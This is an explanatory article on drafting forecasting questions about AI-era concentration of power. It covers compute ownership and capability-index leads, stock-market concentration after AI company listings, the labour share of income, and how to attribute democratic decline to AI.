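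It also needs a download date. The chip-sales file changes daily, according to the *AI Chip Sales Documentation* by You, Somala and Edelman, and the ownership estimates build on it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) names the file that a resolver can download:

> The question resolves yes if the combined share of AI compute owned by Amazon, Google (Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is at least 3.0 percentage points higher for the fourth quarter of 2027 than for the fourth quarter of 2025. Both shares come from a single copy of ai_chip_owners_cumulative_by_designer.csv in Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, downloaded on 1 October 2028. The resolver uses median cumulative holdings in H100-equivalents and rounds only the final difference, to one decimal place. The world total includes China, smuggled chips and "Other", each counted once. Nothing in "Other" counts towards the five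 companies, even if one of them rents the chips. If the file does not cover both quarters, or no longer uses 8-bit operations to convert chips to H100-equivalents, the resolver annuls the question.

Taking both quarters' figures from one file prevents a repeat of the confusion over two thirds and 71 per cent. A rise of three points may be harder to reach than recent growth suggests. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, the share would rise by about nine points in two years, but it can't keep up that pace for long, and Nvidia said that customers outside the group led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

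### A question on use

The dataset on use has no residual, because it covers only five developers. A question can avoid the problem of the world total by asking how compute is divided among them:

> The question resolves yes if one developer accounts for at least 40 per cent of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI combined on 31 December 2027. The resolver uses the medians in H100-equivalents in ai_chip_users_year_end_by_lab.csv, from the first version of Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset that covers that date for all five. If no such version appears by 31 December 2028, the resolver annuls the question. The resolver does not round the figures or the share. The total excludes all other users, including any developers that Epoch adds later. The resolver follows Epoch's rules on whether to count compute that cloud companies use to host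 a developer's models.

OpenAI's share on this measure was 28 per cent at the end of 2025. The rule on hosted models matters because, according to the documentation, the data include the compute used to host Anthropic's models, which Anthropic pays for, but are meant to exclude the compute used to host OpenAI's. Including Microsoft's hosting might have added up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute and raised its share to about 33 per cent. A threshold of 40 per cent is high enough to allow for a change in that rule.

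The criteria name the file because the announcement puts SpaceXAI's compute at 615,000 H100e, while the documentation puts it at 635,000. The difference is too small to affect this question, but Epoch AI released the dataset only on 3 September 2026, so nobody yet knows how large its revisions will be.

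## Counting frontier developers and measuring the leader's advantage

Epoch AI's dataset on chip use includes SpaceXAI and Meta but leaves out Moonshot and Alibaba, two Chinese companies whose best models score slightly higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability. A question about how many there are has to define "near", because the same data can give an answer of two or eight depending on the definition.

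### Compute, law or score

One option is to count developers that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers any company that has trained, or started to train, such a model, and places stricter duties on "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois have their own laws, and the text of a law can change. New York's RAISE Act originally used spending on training compute as its second test, but the legislature replaced this with a revenue test before the law took effect. A forecasting question that uses a legal definition therefore has to name the state and the date of the text.

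A compute threshold is hard to apply because developers rarely publish the figures. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed estimates of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, and labelled both "speculative". A resolver who counted only models with a published estimate above 10^26 would accept Grok 4 and reject GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. The resolver could not classify the leading companies of 2026, because Epoch AI had no estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released that year.

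The legal definitions have the same problem, but California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so a resolver can count those that have done so under the law. That count works for a question about regulation, but for a question about who is ahead, it's better to count developers whose best model scores within a set distance of the leader's, since this requires no secret information.

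### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Single benchmarks are poor yardsticks for this because, as Epoch AI notes, they tend to saturate within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them into one scale. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes in detail, resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

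score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these values together from the available results. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with 155 should score 73 per cent. But an increase in ECI from 170 to 175 raises the expected score only from 98 to 99 per cent, so this benchmark is of little use for comparing very strong models.

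Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The absolute scores have no meaning on their own, but when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the research organization METR.

Because the scores are estimated jointly, new results can also change old scores. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00. In its data from 1 September, Fable 5 led by 162.48 to 161.71. A question about which company was ahead in June could therefore resolve differently depending on when the data was downloaded.

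*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that compares the ECI to IQ, raises a deeper objection. The size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as one from 130 to 140. This is a good reason to avoid questions about whether progress in points has doubled, but it matters less for ranking two models released in the same month.

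### Two developers or eight

The counts below use the September data and include the leader, Anthropic. The second column converts points into time at 14 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the pace since September 2024.

| Distance from the leader | Equivalent lag | Developers | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.7 months | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
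| 10 points | 8.6 months | 8 | Also Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Meta |

Moonshot is 5.2 points behind and Google 5.4, so a threshold of 5.5 points would double the count from two to four. A writer should look for such clusters before choosing a threshold.

The count can also fall without any developer getting worse. Epoch AI has since given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, a score of 167. Against that score, at most four of the eight developers in the September data would be within 10 points. Moonshot and Google are so close to the cutoff that whether they count depends on the decimals of Astra's score. Some of the other developers have since released better models. A count taken just after a major release will usually be too low, so an average over four quarterly dates is more informative.

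### What a gap means in months

The conversion in the table is

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points per year

Epoch AI also gives a rate of about 15 points a year since April 2024, which makes only a slight difference, converting a 2-point gap to 1.6 months instead of 1.7. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the same gap would be three months. If progress speeds up, a fixed gap in points represents less time, so question writers should specify whether they mean a gap in points or in time.

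Another way to measure the lag is to look up when the best available model first matched the follower's score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, released in August 2026, scored 155.16 points, a level OpenAI passed six months earlier with GPT-5.3 Codex. The formula gives a similar 6.3 months. But the formula is safer for a resolution rule, because a small difference in score can change the lag found by lookup by months. If Meta's score were 0.1 points lower, GPT-5.2 Pro would have matched it in December 2025, and the lag would be almost eight months.

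Uncertainty in the scores affects both methods. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro is nearly as wide. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 60 per cent chance that Fable 5 is really ahead. A 95 per cent chance would require a gap of about 4.4 points, or nearly four months of progress. Most leading models are scored on many of the same tests, so the errors probably aren't fully independent, and a somewhat smaller gap may be enough.

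### Seventeen changes at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article on an Epoch AI analysis published in mid-2026.

That figure counts models, and OpenAI often replaced its own, so it makes competition between companies look fiercer than it was. The September data also show 17 new leading models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the lead passed to a different company only nine times. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days. OpenAI held it for about 80 per cent of the period, including three spells of roughly six to seven months.

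Anyone writing a question about whether "the lead will change hands" therefore needs to specify whether it refers to models or developers. OpenAI's record isn't evidence of dominance, because many of its margins were tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of the lead in February 2026, well inside the margin of error.

### How far behind open models are

Because open-weight models are available to everyone, their lag indicates how long a closed developer can keep a capability to itself. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. The September data allow a rough update:

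| Open-weight model | Release | First closed model to reach its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The lag in 2026 looks longer than Epoch's average, though this is based on four selected models and the look-up method gives unstable estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, which is a close match.

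All four open models are Chinese, so the figures are also evidence about the American lead over China. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts that lead at about seven months and attributes it to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. The true gap may well be larger than the ECI shows. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, which would inflate their scores.

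### What public rankings miss

A ranking can include one version of a model and omit another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is on general sale, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Epoch's September data include Fable 5 but no Mythos model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI also restricts its best security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers.

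Safeguards can affect the public version's score too. When Fable 5 flags a request as risky, an older model may answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that this happened on roughly 8 per cent of tasks in the Intelligence Index, a rival ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Evaluators differ on whether to accept the older model's answer or score the task as a failure.

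The bigger omission is models that developers have not yet released. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were already using it. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. At the usual pace, models gain about 2.3 points in two months, roughly three times the 0.8 points that separated Anthropic and OpenAI in September. The gap between a company's internal and public models can therefore be larger than the gap between companies' public models. Outsiders can't tell which company has the strongest internal model, and the company that waits longest before releasing will look weaker than it is.

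Saturated tests may also hide a large lead. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro extended 3 points below its score and 9 points above it, probably because near-perfect results on many benchmarks establish a model's minimum ability but give little indication of its maximum.

Publishers respond to saturation with harder tests, which can make new scores incomparable with old ones. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a record score of 66. Eight days later, it listed the same model at 53, level with GPT-6 Astra, because it had revised the index. A question about whether any model will score 70 on this index needs to name the version.

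### Could a two-month lead last?

Some people worry that even a two-month lead could grow, because AI may speed up AI research. Suppose a developer is 2 points ahead and its models double its pace to 28 points a year, while its rivals continue at 14. A year later it's 16 points ahead, which is almost 14 months of progress at the rivals' pace.

But if the rivals get the same boost once their own models reach that level, they get it 1.7 months later. The gap then stops growing at 4 points, which at the new pace is again a lead of 1.7 months. The lead becomes permanent only if something keeps the rivals from getting the same boost, such as a chip shortage or a discovery that the leader keeps secret.

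There is little sign of such a runaway so far. Anthropic judges that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 speed up its own research by an amount in line with current trends, and says that METR's external tests were consistent with this. Both judgements depend on access that outsiders don't have. Transformer argues that a lead of even a few months also matters because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities.

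To distinguish a lasting lead from a brief one, a rule needs a margin larger than the measurement error, several dates, and a check that rivals aren't catching up:

> The question resolves yes if one developer meets both conditions in 2028. First, its best model leads every other developer's best model by at least 5.0 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 March, 30 June, 30 September and 31 December. Second, its lead on 31 December is at least as large as on 31 March. All scores come from a single copy of the index downloaded on 1 March 2029. A model counts from the day any paying customer can use it, even if the developer later suspends access. Models restricted to approved customers do not count. If the index does not cover models released up to 31 December 2028, the resolver annuls the question.

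The clause on suspended access is there because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time after its launch and later restored it.

Based on the September data, GPT-4 would have narrowly met the first condition in 2023. Its lead was 5.1 points at the end of that year, and Claude 3 Opus overtook it two months later. The question would still have resolved no under the second condition, because the lead had been more than three times as large in March. It would also have resolved no for 2024 and 2025, because no developer held the lead on all four dates in either year.

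## Stock-market concentration and the capital share of income

A lead in AI gives a company economic power only if it brings in money, and share prices reflect how much investors expect the company to earn. Stock-market figures are also public and change daily, so question writers often use them. But a share price depends mostly on profits expected in the distant future, so it is a weak measure of the power a company holds now.

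A company's weight in a stock index is its market capitalization (share price times number of shares) as a percentage of the index's total. The S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies, counts only the "float", meaning shares that the public can trade. In the simplest model of a share price, investors add up all future payouts and discount the later ones more heavily:

value = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

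Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $10 billion next year, expect that payout to grow by 5 per cent a year, and discount future payouts at 8 per cent a year. The company is then worth $333 billion, and about three quarters of that comes from payouts more than ten years away. If the discount rate rises to 9 per cent, the value drops to $250 billion, even though the company has the same customers and staff.

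Nvidia is a real example. UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*, which relays a Fortune report, says that Nvidia's shares rose by 31 per cent over a short period in which the S&P 500 rose by 4.7 per cent. Nvidia's weight in the index therefore grew by about a quarter, but its share of the chip market can hardly have changed that much in that time.

### The ten largest companies since 1965

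In late November 2026, the ten largest stocks made up about 39 per cent of the S&P 500 and the five largest technology companies 29 per cent, according to UA.News. finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026) gives the same share for the ten largest on 2 November, and a combined 30.8 per cent for Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

The longest series for the index starts in 1965 and appears in *In the Shadows of Giants*, by S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the index. Chase compares today's level with that of the dot-com era. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) and RBC Wealth Management's *The 'Great Narrowing'* give slightly different figures for 2015.

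| Date | Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Around 40% |
| Dot-com era | About 28% |
| 2015 | 17% (Carlson) or 19% (RBC, end of year) |
| October 2024 | About 36.4% |
| June 2025 | Almost 40% |
| June 2026 | About 38% |
| November 2026 | About 39% |

The share has hardly changed since mid-2025, despite the AI boom. The six technology companies gained only 0.6 percentage points in the two years to November 2026. Most of the other gains in the top ten came from Broadcom, Tesla and the drug maker Eli Lilly, according to finanzen.at.

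High concentration also does not necessarily mean that the same companies stay dominant. The top ten's share has returned to its 1960s peak, but S&P Dow Jones Indices found that none of the ten largest companies of June 2025 was in the index in 1965, even counting corporate predecessors.

Sources also disagree about recent figures. Chase puts the share at 38 per cent in July 2026, while Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, puts it at 43 per cent in the same month. Counting Alphabet's two share classes separately can't explain the five-point gap, because it would only push the tenth largest company out of the top ten. That company had at most about 2 per cent in November, when the four other companies in the top ten had 8.2 per cent between them. A question with a threshold of 40 per cent has to name its source, because the answer would depend on which one is used.

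The choice of index matters even more. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reports that nine companies make up about 65 per cent of the Nasdaq-100, which covers large non-financial companies on one exchange.

### When prices fall but market positions don't

Suppose the ten largest companies have 39 per cent of the index, and their shares fall by 30 per cent while all others fall by 5 per cent. The new share is

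0.39 × 0.70 / (0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.95) = 32 per cent

A question that asks whether stock-market concentration will fall by five points can resolve yes even if Nvidia still sells the same proportion of AI chips and Amazon still runs the same data centres. This is a likely outcome, because concentration tends to move with the market. Carlson cites research by Mauboussin and Callahan, who found that S&P 500 returns were above average when concentration was rising and below average when it was falling.

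A fall in share prices that affects all companies equally doesn't change the ten largest companies' share of the index. In late November 2026, the S&P 500 was about 8 per cent below its October record, but the top ten still made up about 39 per cent of the index.

A company's share of profits measures its current position better than its share of market value does. RBC calculates that the ten largest companies had about 19 per cent of both the index's value and its earnings at the end of 2015. If their share of value is well above their share of earnings, investors expect their profits to grow faster than other companies' or consider them safer.

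### What happens when an AI company lists

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had listed in June. OpenAI was still private at the start of December. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

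In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided that newly listed companies, however large, must still wait 12 months to join the S&P 500. It also requires a profit in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.29 billion for the third quarter, mostly from a non-cash charge, so it may have to wait beyond November 2027. Other indices have shorter minimum waits, which The Straits Times' *SpaceX, other mega IPOs denied fast index entry by S&P* (2026) puts at 15 trading days for the Nasdaq-100 and five for FTSE Russell's indices. Anthropic was due to join the Russell 1000 on 14 December and the Nasdaq-100 a week later.

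For now, only two of the five developers in Epoch AI's data on chip use, Google and Meta, have parent companies in the S&P 500. A question about AI developers' weight in that index would leave out the other three.

A measure that covers all listed companies does react at once, but not always upwards. The newcomer adds to the total as well, and if it enters the top ten, it pushes another company out. If the top ten have a share *s* and the tenth company is worth *w*, a new company raises the top ten's share only if its value is more than

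w / (1 − s)

If the ten largest companies make up 39 per cent of the market and the tenth is worth $1.1 trillion, a newly listed company has to be worth more than $1.8 trillion to raise the top-ten share. The table is based on an assumed stock market worth $70 trillion, with large technology and AI companies making up 30 per cent of it before the listing.

| Value of the new AI company | Ten largest companies | Technology and AI companies |
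|---|---|---|
| No listing | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| $1.1 trillion | 38.4% | 31.1% |
| $1.5 trillion | 38.7% | 31.5% |
| $2.5 trillion | 39.6% | 32.4% |

The false signal is largest for a question about AI companies as a group. Their share of the market jumps by a point or more on the morning the new company lists, although it had the same models and customers the day before. Part of the jump is double counting, because Amazon's and Google's share prices presumably already reflected their stakes in Anthropic, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports are worth more than $100 billion each.

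Even the company's value depends on which shares are counted and when. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares it may have to issue later. The shares opened at $111.50, fell below $83 and then rose above the opening price within about three weeks. Such swings are common. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reprinted CBS report, cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 very large listings, more than half of which fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in their first year.

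Lock-ups cause a further, slower distortion. Including the extra shares the underwriters sold, the offering came to $93.5 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). The shares sold equal about 8.5 per cent of the existing shares. Most other holders cannot sell for up to 180 or 365 days. As these restrictions end, the float grows, and the company's weight in a float-based index can increase severalfold even if its share price does not change.

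Stock-market concentration and the capital share of income don't show who controls a company. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the co-founders or the trust, so an investor could buy every share on the market without gaining control.

A question about the S&P 500 can remove the effect of listings and reduce that of short-lived price swings:

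> The question resolves yes if the ten largest companies make up at least 45.0 per cent of the S&P 500, averaged over the last trading days of March, June, September and December 2028. The resolver uses the daily holdings of the SPDR S&P 500 ETF Trust, a fund that tracks the index, and combines each company's share classes. The resolver excludes cash and any company first listed after 1 January 2026 from both the top ten and the total.

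### How statistical offices divide income

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, including employers' pension and insurance contributions. The capital share is usually calculated as the remainder, which includes profits, rent and interest, as well as taxes on production unless the statistician removes them.

The income of the self-employed is partly labour income and partly capital income. A plumber's earnings, for example, are a return on both the plumber's work and the plumber's van. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, employees receive 55, companies and landlords 35, and the self-employed 10. The self-employed work 12 per cent of all hours.

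| Treatment of the self-employed | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Count none of their income as labour | 55.0% |
| Divide their income in the same ratio as everyone else's | 61.1% |
| Assume they earn employees' average hourly pay | 62.5% |
| Count all of their income as labour | 65.0% |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the third method for its main measure, which covers businesses outside farming. If the self-employed start earning less per hour than employees, this method overstates their labour income.

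Depreciation, the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, can even reverse the direction of the result. Suppose depreciation is 17 in the same economy. Under the second method, labour's share of net income (after depreciation) is 61.1 / 83, or 73.6 per cent. Companies then buy AI chips that become obsolete within a few years, which raises depreciation to 20, while labour's gross share falls to 59.1 per cent. Its net share is now 59.1 / 80, or 73.9 per cent. Labour's gross share has fallen by two points but its net share has risen slightly, because the additional capital income only pays for replacing chips. The gross measure is more common, but the net one is better for a question about who is getting richer.

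Revisions can be large because statistical offices sometimes redefine investment. Take a company with an output of 100 that pays 60 in wages, including 5 to researchers. If statisticians start counting the research as an investment that the company makes for itself, output rises to 105 and the labour share falls from 60 to 57.1 per cent. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis made this change in 2013 and applied it to past years as well. The 2025 international standard for national accounts adds data to the list of investments, and many countries plan to adopt it around 2030. A question that runs past that date should allow for it:

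> The question resolves yes if employee compensation as a percentage of US gross domestic income is at least 2.0 percentage points lower in 2029 than in 2026. Both figures come from a single copy of Table 1.11 of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts, downloaded on 1 November 2030. If the bureau has started counting data as investment by then, the resolver annuls the question.

This measure leaves out the self-employed, so a large shift into self-employment would lower it too.

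### Why the labour share fell before generative AI

The American labour share fell markedly in the early 2000s, long before ChatGPT. Economists still disagree about why, and Akimitsu reviews the explanations based on market power. Autor and colleagues argue that business shifted to a few "superstar" firms that spend less of their revenue on wages. If so, the national share can fall even if no individual company's does.

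De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average markup, the margin between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. If wages had stayed a constant share of that cost, this rise alone would have reduced a labour share of 60 per cent to about 45 (60 × 1.21 / 1.61). The actual decline over the same period was much smaller. Either the estimate is too high or companies spent part of the extra margin on staff whose pay doesn't count towards the cost of one more unit, such as researchers and managers.

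Barkai divides the income that doesn't go to labour into a normal return on equipment and buildings, and pure profit. He finds that labour's share and the normal return both declined while pure profit rose. The distinction matters for AI because replacing workers with machines should raise the normal return, while market power should raise pure profit. But the split depends on the assumed rate of return. If the capital stock is worth three times annual income, raising that rate from 10 to 11 per cent moves three percentage points of income from pure profit to the normal return.

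A third explanation is that part of the decline is an artefact of measurement. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the main American measure came from the treatment of the self-employed. In 2020, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng attributed the entire postwar decline to counting software, research and similar spending as investment. These explanations can overlap, since a superstar firm may have both high markups and a large research budget. If the labour share falls in 2028, a resolver can't just subtract the old trend, because economists disagree about what caused it and whether it would have continued.

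### How much AI could have changed so far

Korinek and Vipra (2025), whose work Akimitsu summarizes, argue that economies of scale in computing, data and talent tend to concentrate the market for AI models. If so, AI could repeat the superstar pattern. But their argument is about market structure, and a leading developer's accounts don't yet show large profits.

According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Much of the money that customers pay for its models therefore goes to chip makers, cloud companies and builders, which pay some of it to their workers.

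Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion, still only about 0.2 per cent of American GDP. Even if all of it had been profit earned in the United States, it would have raised the national capital share by only about 0.2 percentage points. AI could have a much larger effect if customers replace employees with software, but that effect would be spread across the accounts of thousands of companies and hard to separate from job cuts made for other reasons.

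An AI company's stock-market listing can temporarily raise the labour share of income. The US national accounts treat most employee share awards as wages when employees receive the shares or exercise their options, so some of the gains in the company's value count as labour income.

### A higher capital share with more owners

The capital share doesn't show how many people receive the income. If a country's citizens owned all its companies equally through a public fund, the capital share could rise to 80 per cent without making anyone richer than anyone else. The share of national income that goes to the richest 1 per cent is

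labour share × their part of labour income + capital share × their part of capital income

Suppose a group receives 10 per cent of labour income and 35 per cent of capital income, and the capital share of national income is 40 per cent. The group then receives 20 per cent of national income. If the capital share rises to 50 per cent while the group's share of capital income falls to 26 per cent, it receives only 18 per cent of national income.

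Retirement savings spread ownership somewhat. UA.News cites a calculation by the broker Charles Schwab that someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $29,000 in the five largest stocks. These savers receive part of the profits but have little influence over the companies, since the fund manager usually votes their shares.

Question writers need data on households' wealth to find out whether ownership is becoming more concentrated. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts estimate every quarter how much of the country's shares and other assets each wealth group holds, up to the richest 0.1 per cent. They are partly based on a survey done every three years, so the quarters in between depend on modelling. The survey also excludes the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list, whom the Federal Reserve adds separately.

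Even the richest 0.1 per cent includes more than 100,000 households, far too many for a question about a handful of people. Resolving such a question requires data on the holdings of named individuals, including private companies and trusts, and the votes attached to them. Listed companies have to disclose their large shareholders and voting arrangements, so a question writer could ask whether groups of ten people or fewer will hold a majority of votes in at least three named AI developers. While OpenAI remains private, the answer for that company may depend on documents that a resolver can't obtain.

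## Deciding whether AI caused a democratic decline

The American labour share started falling long before ChatGPT came out, and so did the democracy scores of most countries that V-Dem now lists as autocratizing. According to the start years that Nord and colleagues give, 36 of the 44 countries on the 2026 list were already declining by the end of 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, may have played a part in some of these declines. But a question without an attribution clause can resolve yes even if AI played no part in the decline.

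### How often countries decline anyway

The ten countries that V-Dem added in 2026 don't give a yearly base rate, because their declines began in different years between 2013 and 2024. Nord and colleagues cite a better figure from an article by Staffan Lindberg, which is 105 autocratization episodes in 75 countries over the past 25 years. That is 4.2 a year, or about 2.3 per cent of 179 countries.

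The rate is probably higher for democracies. Of the 44 current episodes, 28 began in a democracy. If the same share applies to all 105 episodes, and the world had about 90 democracies throughout, roughly 3 per cent of democracies started to decline each year. The rate must be higher still among democracies that aren't already declining, since a country can't start an episode while it is in one.

The rate of autocratization also changes over time. V-Dem counts 12 autocratizing countries in 2005, 50 in 2021 and 44 in 2025. Chatbots can't have caused the rise to 2021, and whatever did cause it may still be having an effect.

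A sudden fall in a country's LDI score is not a sign that AI caused it. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop than the United States had in 2025. Five of those drops followed military coups, and the sixth followed a "self-coup" in Tunisia.

### Four things "caused by AI" can mean

Suppose a government uses facial recognition to find protest organizers, arrests them and then postpones an election. If the protesters would have forced the government to hold the vote had it not used AI, AI was a necessary cause of the decline. If the government would have postponed the election anyway, but AI let it silence more of its critics, AI was a contributing cause. If the government would have gained the same control without AI, but two years later, AI was an accelerator. If ordinary police work would have found the same organizers just as quickly, AI was only an instrument.

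Each meaning needs its own attribution clause. The examples below assume that the question already requires v2x_libdem to fall by at least 0.10 between 2026 and 2029 and names a panel of five experts on the country, who decide by majority vote.

- Necessary cause: "The panel finds it more likely than not that the score would have fallen by less than 0.10 if the government and its allies had not used AI systems."
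- Contributing cause: "The panel finds it more likely than not that the fall would have been at least a quarter smaller without such use."
- Accelerator: "The panel finds it more likely than not that the score would still have reached its 2029 level without such use, but at least two years later."
- Instrument: "A court judgment, an official audit, or a report by Reuters or the Associated Press states as fact that a national government body used an AI system between 2027 and 2029 to identify, track or censor people because of their political activity."

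A resolver can check only the instrument clause against documents. The other three depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, so forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment as well as events in the country. Naming the panel members in advance helps a little, because forecasters can then read what each of them has written.

The instrument clause also needs a definition of AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems support authoritarian practices, counts AI-driven disinformation and automated censorship as uses of AI, but not internet shutdowns or bans on news sites. This distinction is sensible because a government can order network operators to switch off the internet without using AI.

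### The attributable fraction

For a large group of countries, the question of cause has a numerical form. If p0 is the yearly chance that a democracy starts to decline without AI, and p1 is the chance with AI, the share of declines attributable to AI is

attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose that AI raises a democracy's yearly chance of decline from 4 to 5 per cent. The attributable fraction is then 20 per cent. Over ten years, 87 democracies would produce about 44 declines instead of 35. Without AI, the number of declines would have a standard deviation of √(87 × 10 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 5.8, so the excess is only 1.5 standard deviations.

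| Yearly chance with AI | Attributable fraction | Declines in ten years | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 44 | 1.5 |
| 6% | 33% | 52 | 3.0 |
| 8% | 50% | 70 | 6.0 |

A conventional statistical test, which requires a difference of about two standard deviations, would detect the rise from 4 to 5 per cent only about one time in three. Even that is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that countries decline independently and that the 4 per cent rate is known exactly, although the real rate has changed a lot since 2005. It also assumes that every decline shows up at once, whereas V-Dem's episode rules often identify a decline only years after it began. A doubling of the rate would be much easier to detect.

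The attributable fraction measures only AI's net effect on the number of declines. The Carnegie Endowment points out that AI can also improve political representation, citizen participation and the work of government, so it may prevent some declines. If AI prevented 10 of the 35 expected declines and caused 19 others, the total would still be 44 and the attributable fraction 20 per cent. But 19 of the 44 declines, or 43 per cent, would not have happened without AI. The attributable fraction is therefore a minimum for the share of declines in which AI was a necessary cause. It leaves out declines that AI only made deeper, and most of those that it only brought forward within the ten years.

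The attributable fraction of 20 per cent is not enough on its own to conclude that AI was probably a necessary cause of the decline in a single country. AI would have to more than double the yearly rate to pass a "more likely than not" test on that basis alone. Otherwise, a resolver needs evidence about the country itself to resolve the question as yes.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

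The best causal evidence concerns repression inside an established autocracy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies and linked them to prefectures, the level of government below the province.

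Comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading, because the police buy more AI after unrest. The researchers found that when unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of AI were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter.

The researchers used weather to get around this problem. When people protest in one part of China, the weather in other places affects whether people there protest too. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations, and the strongest was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI.

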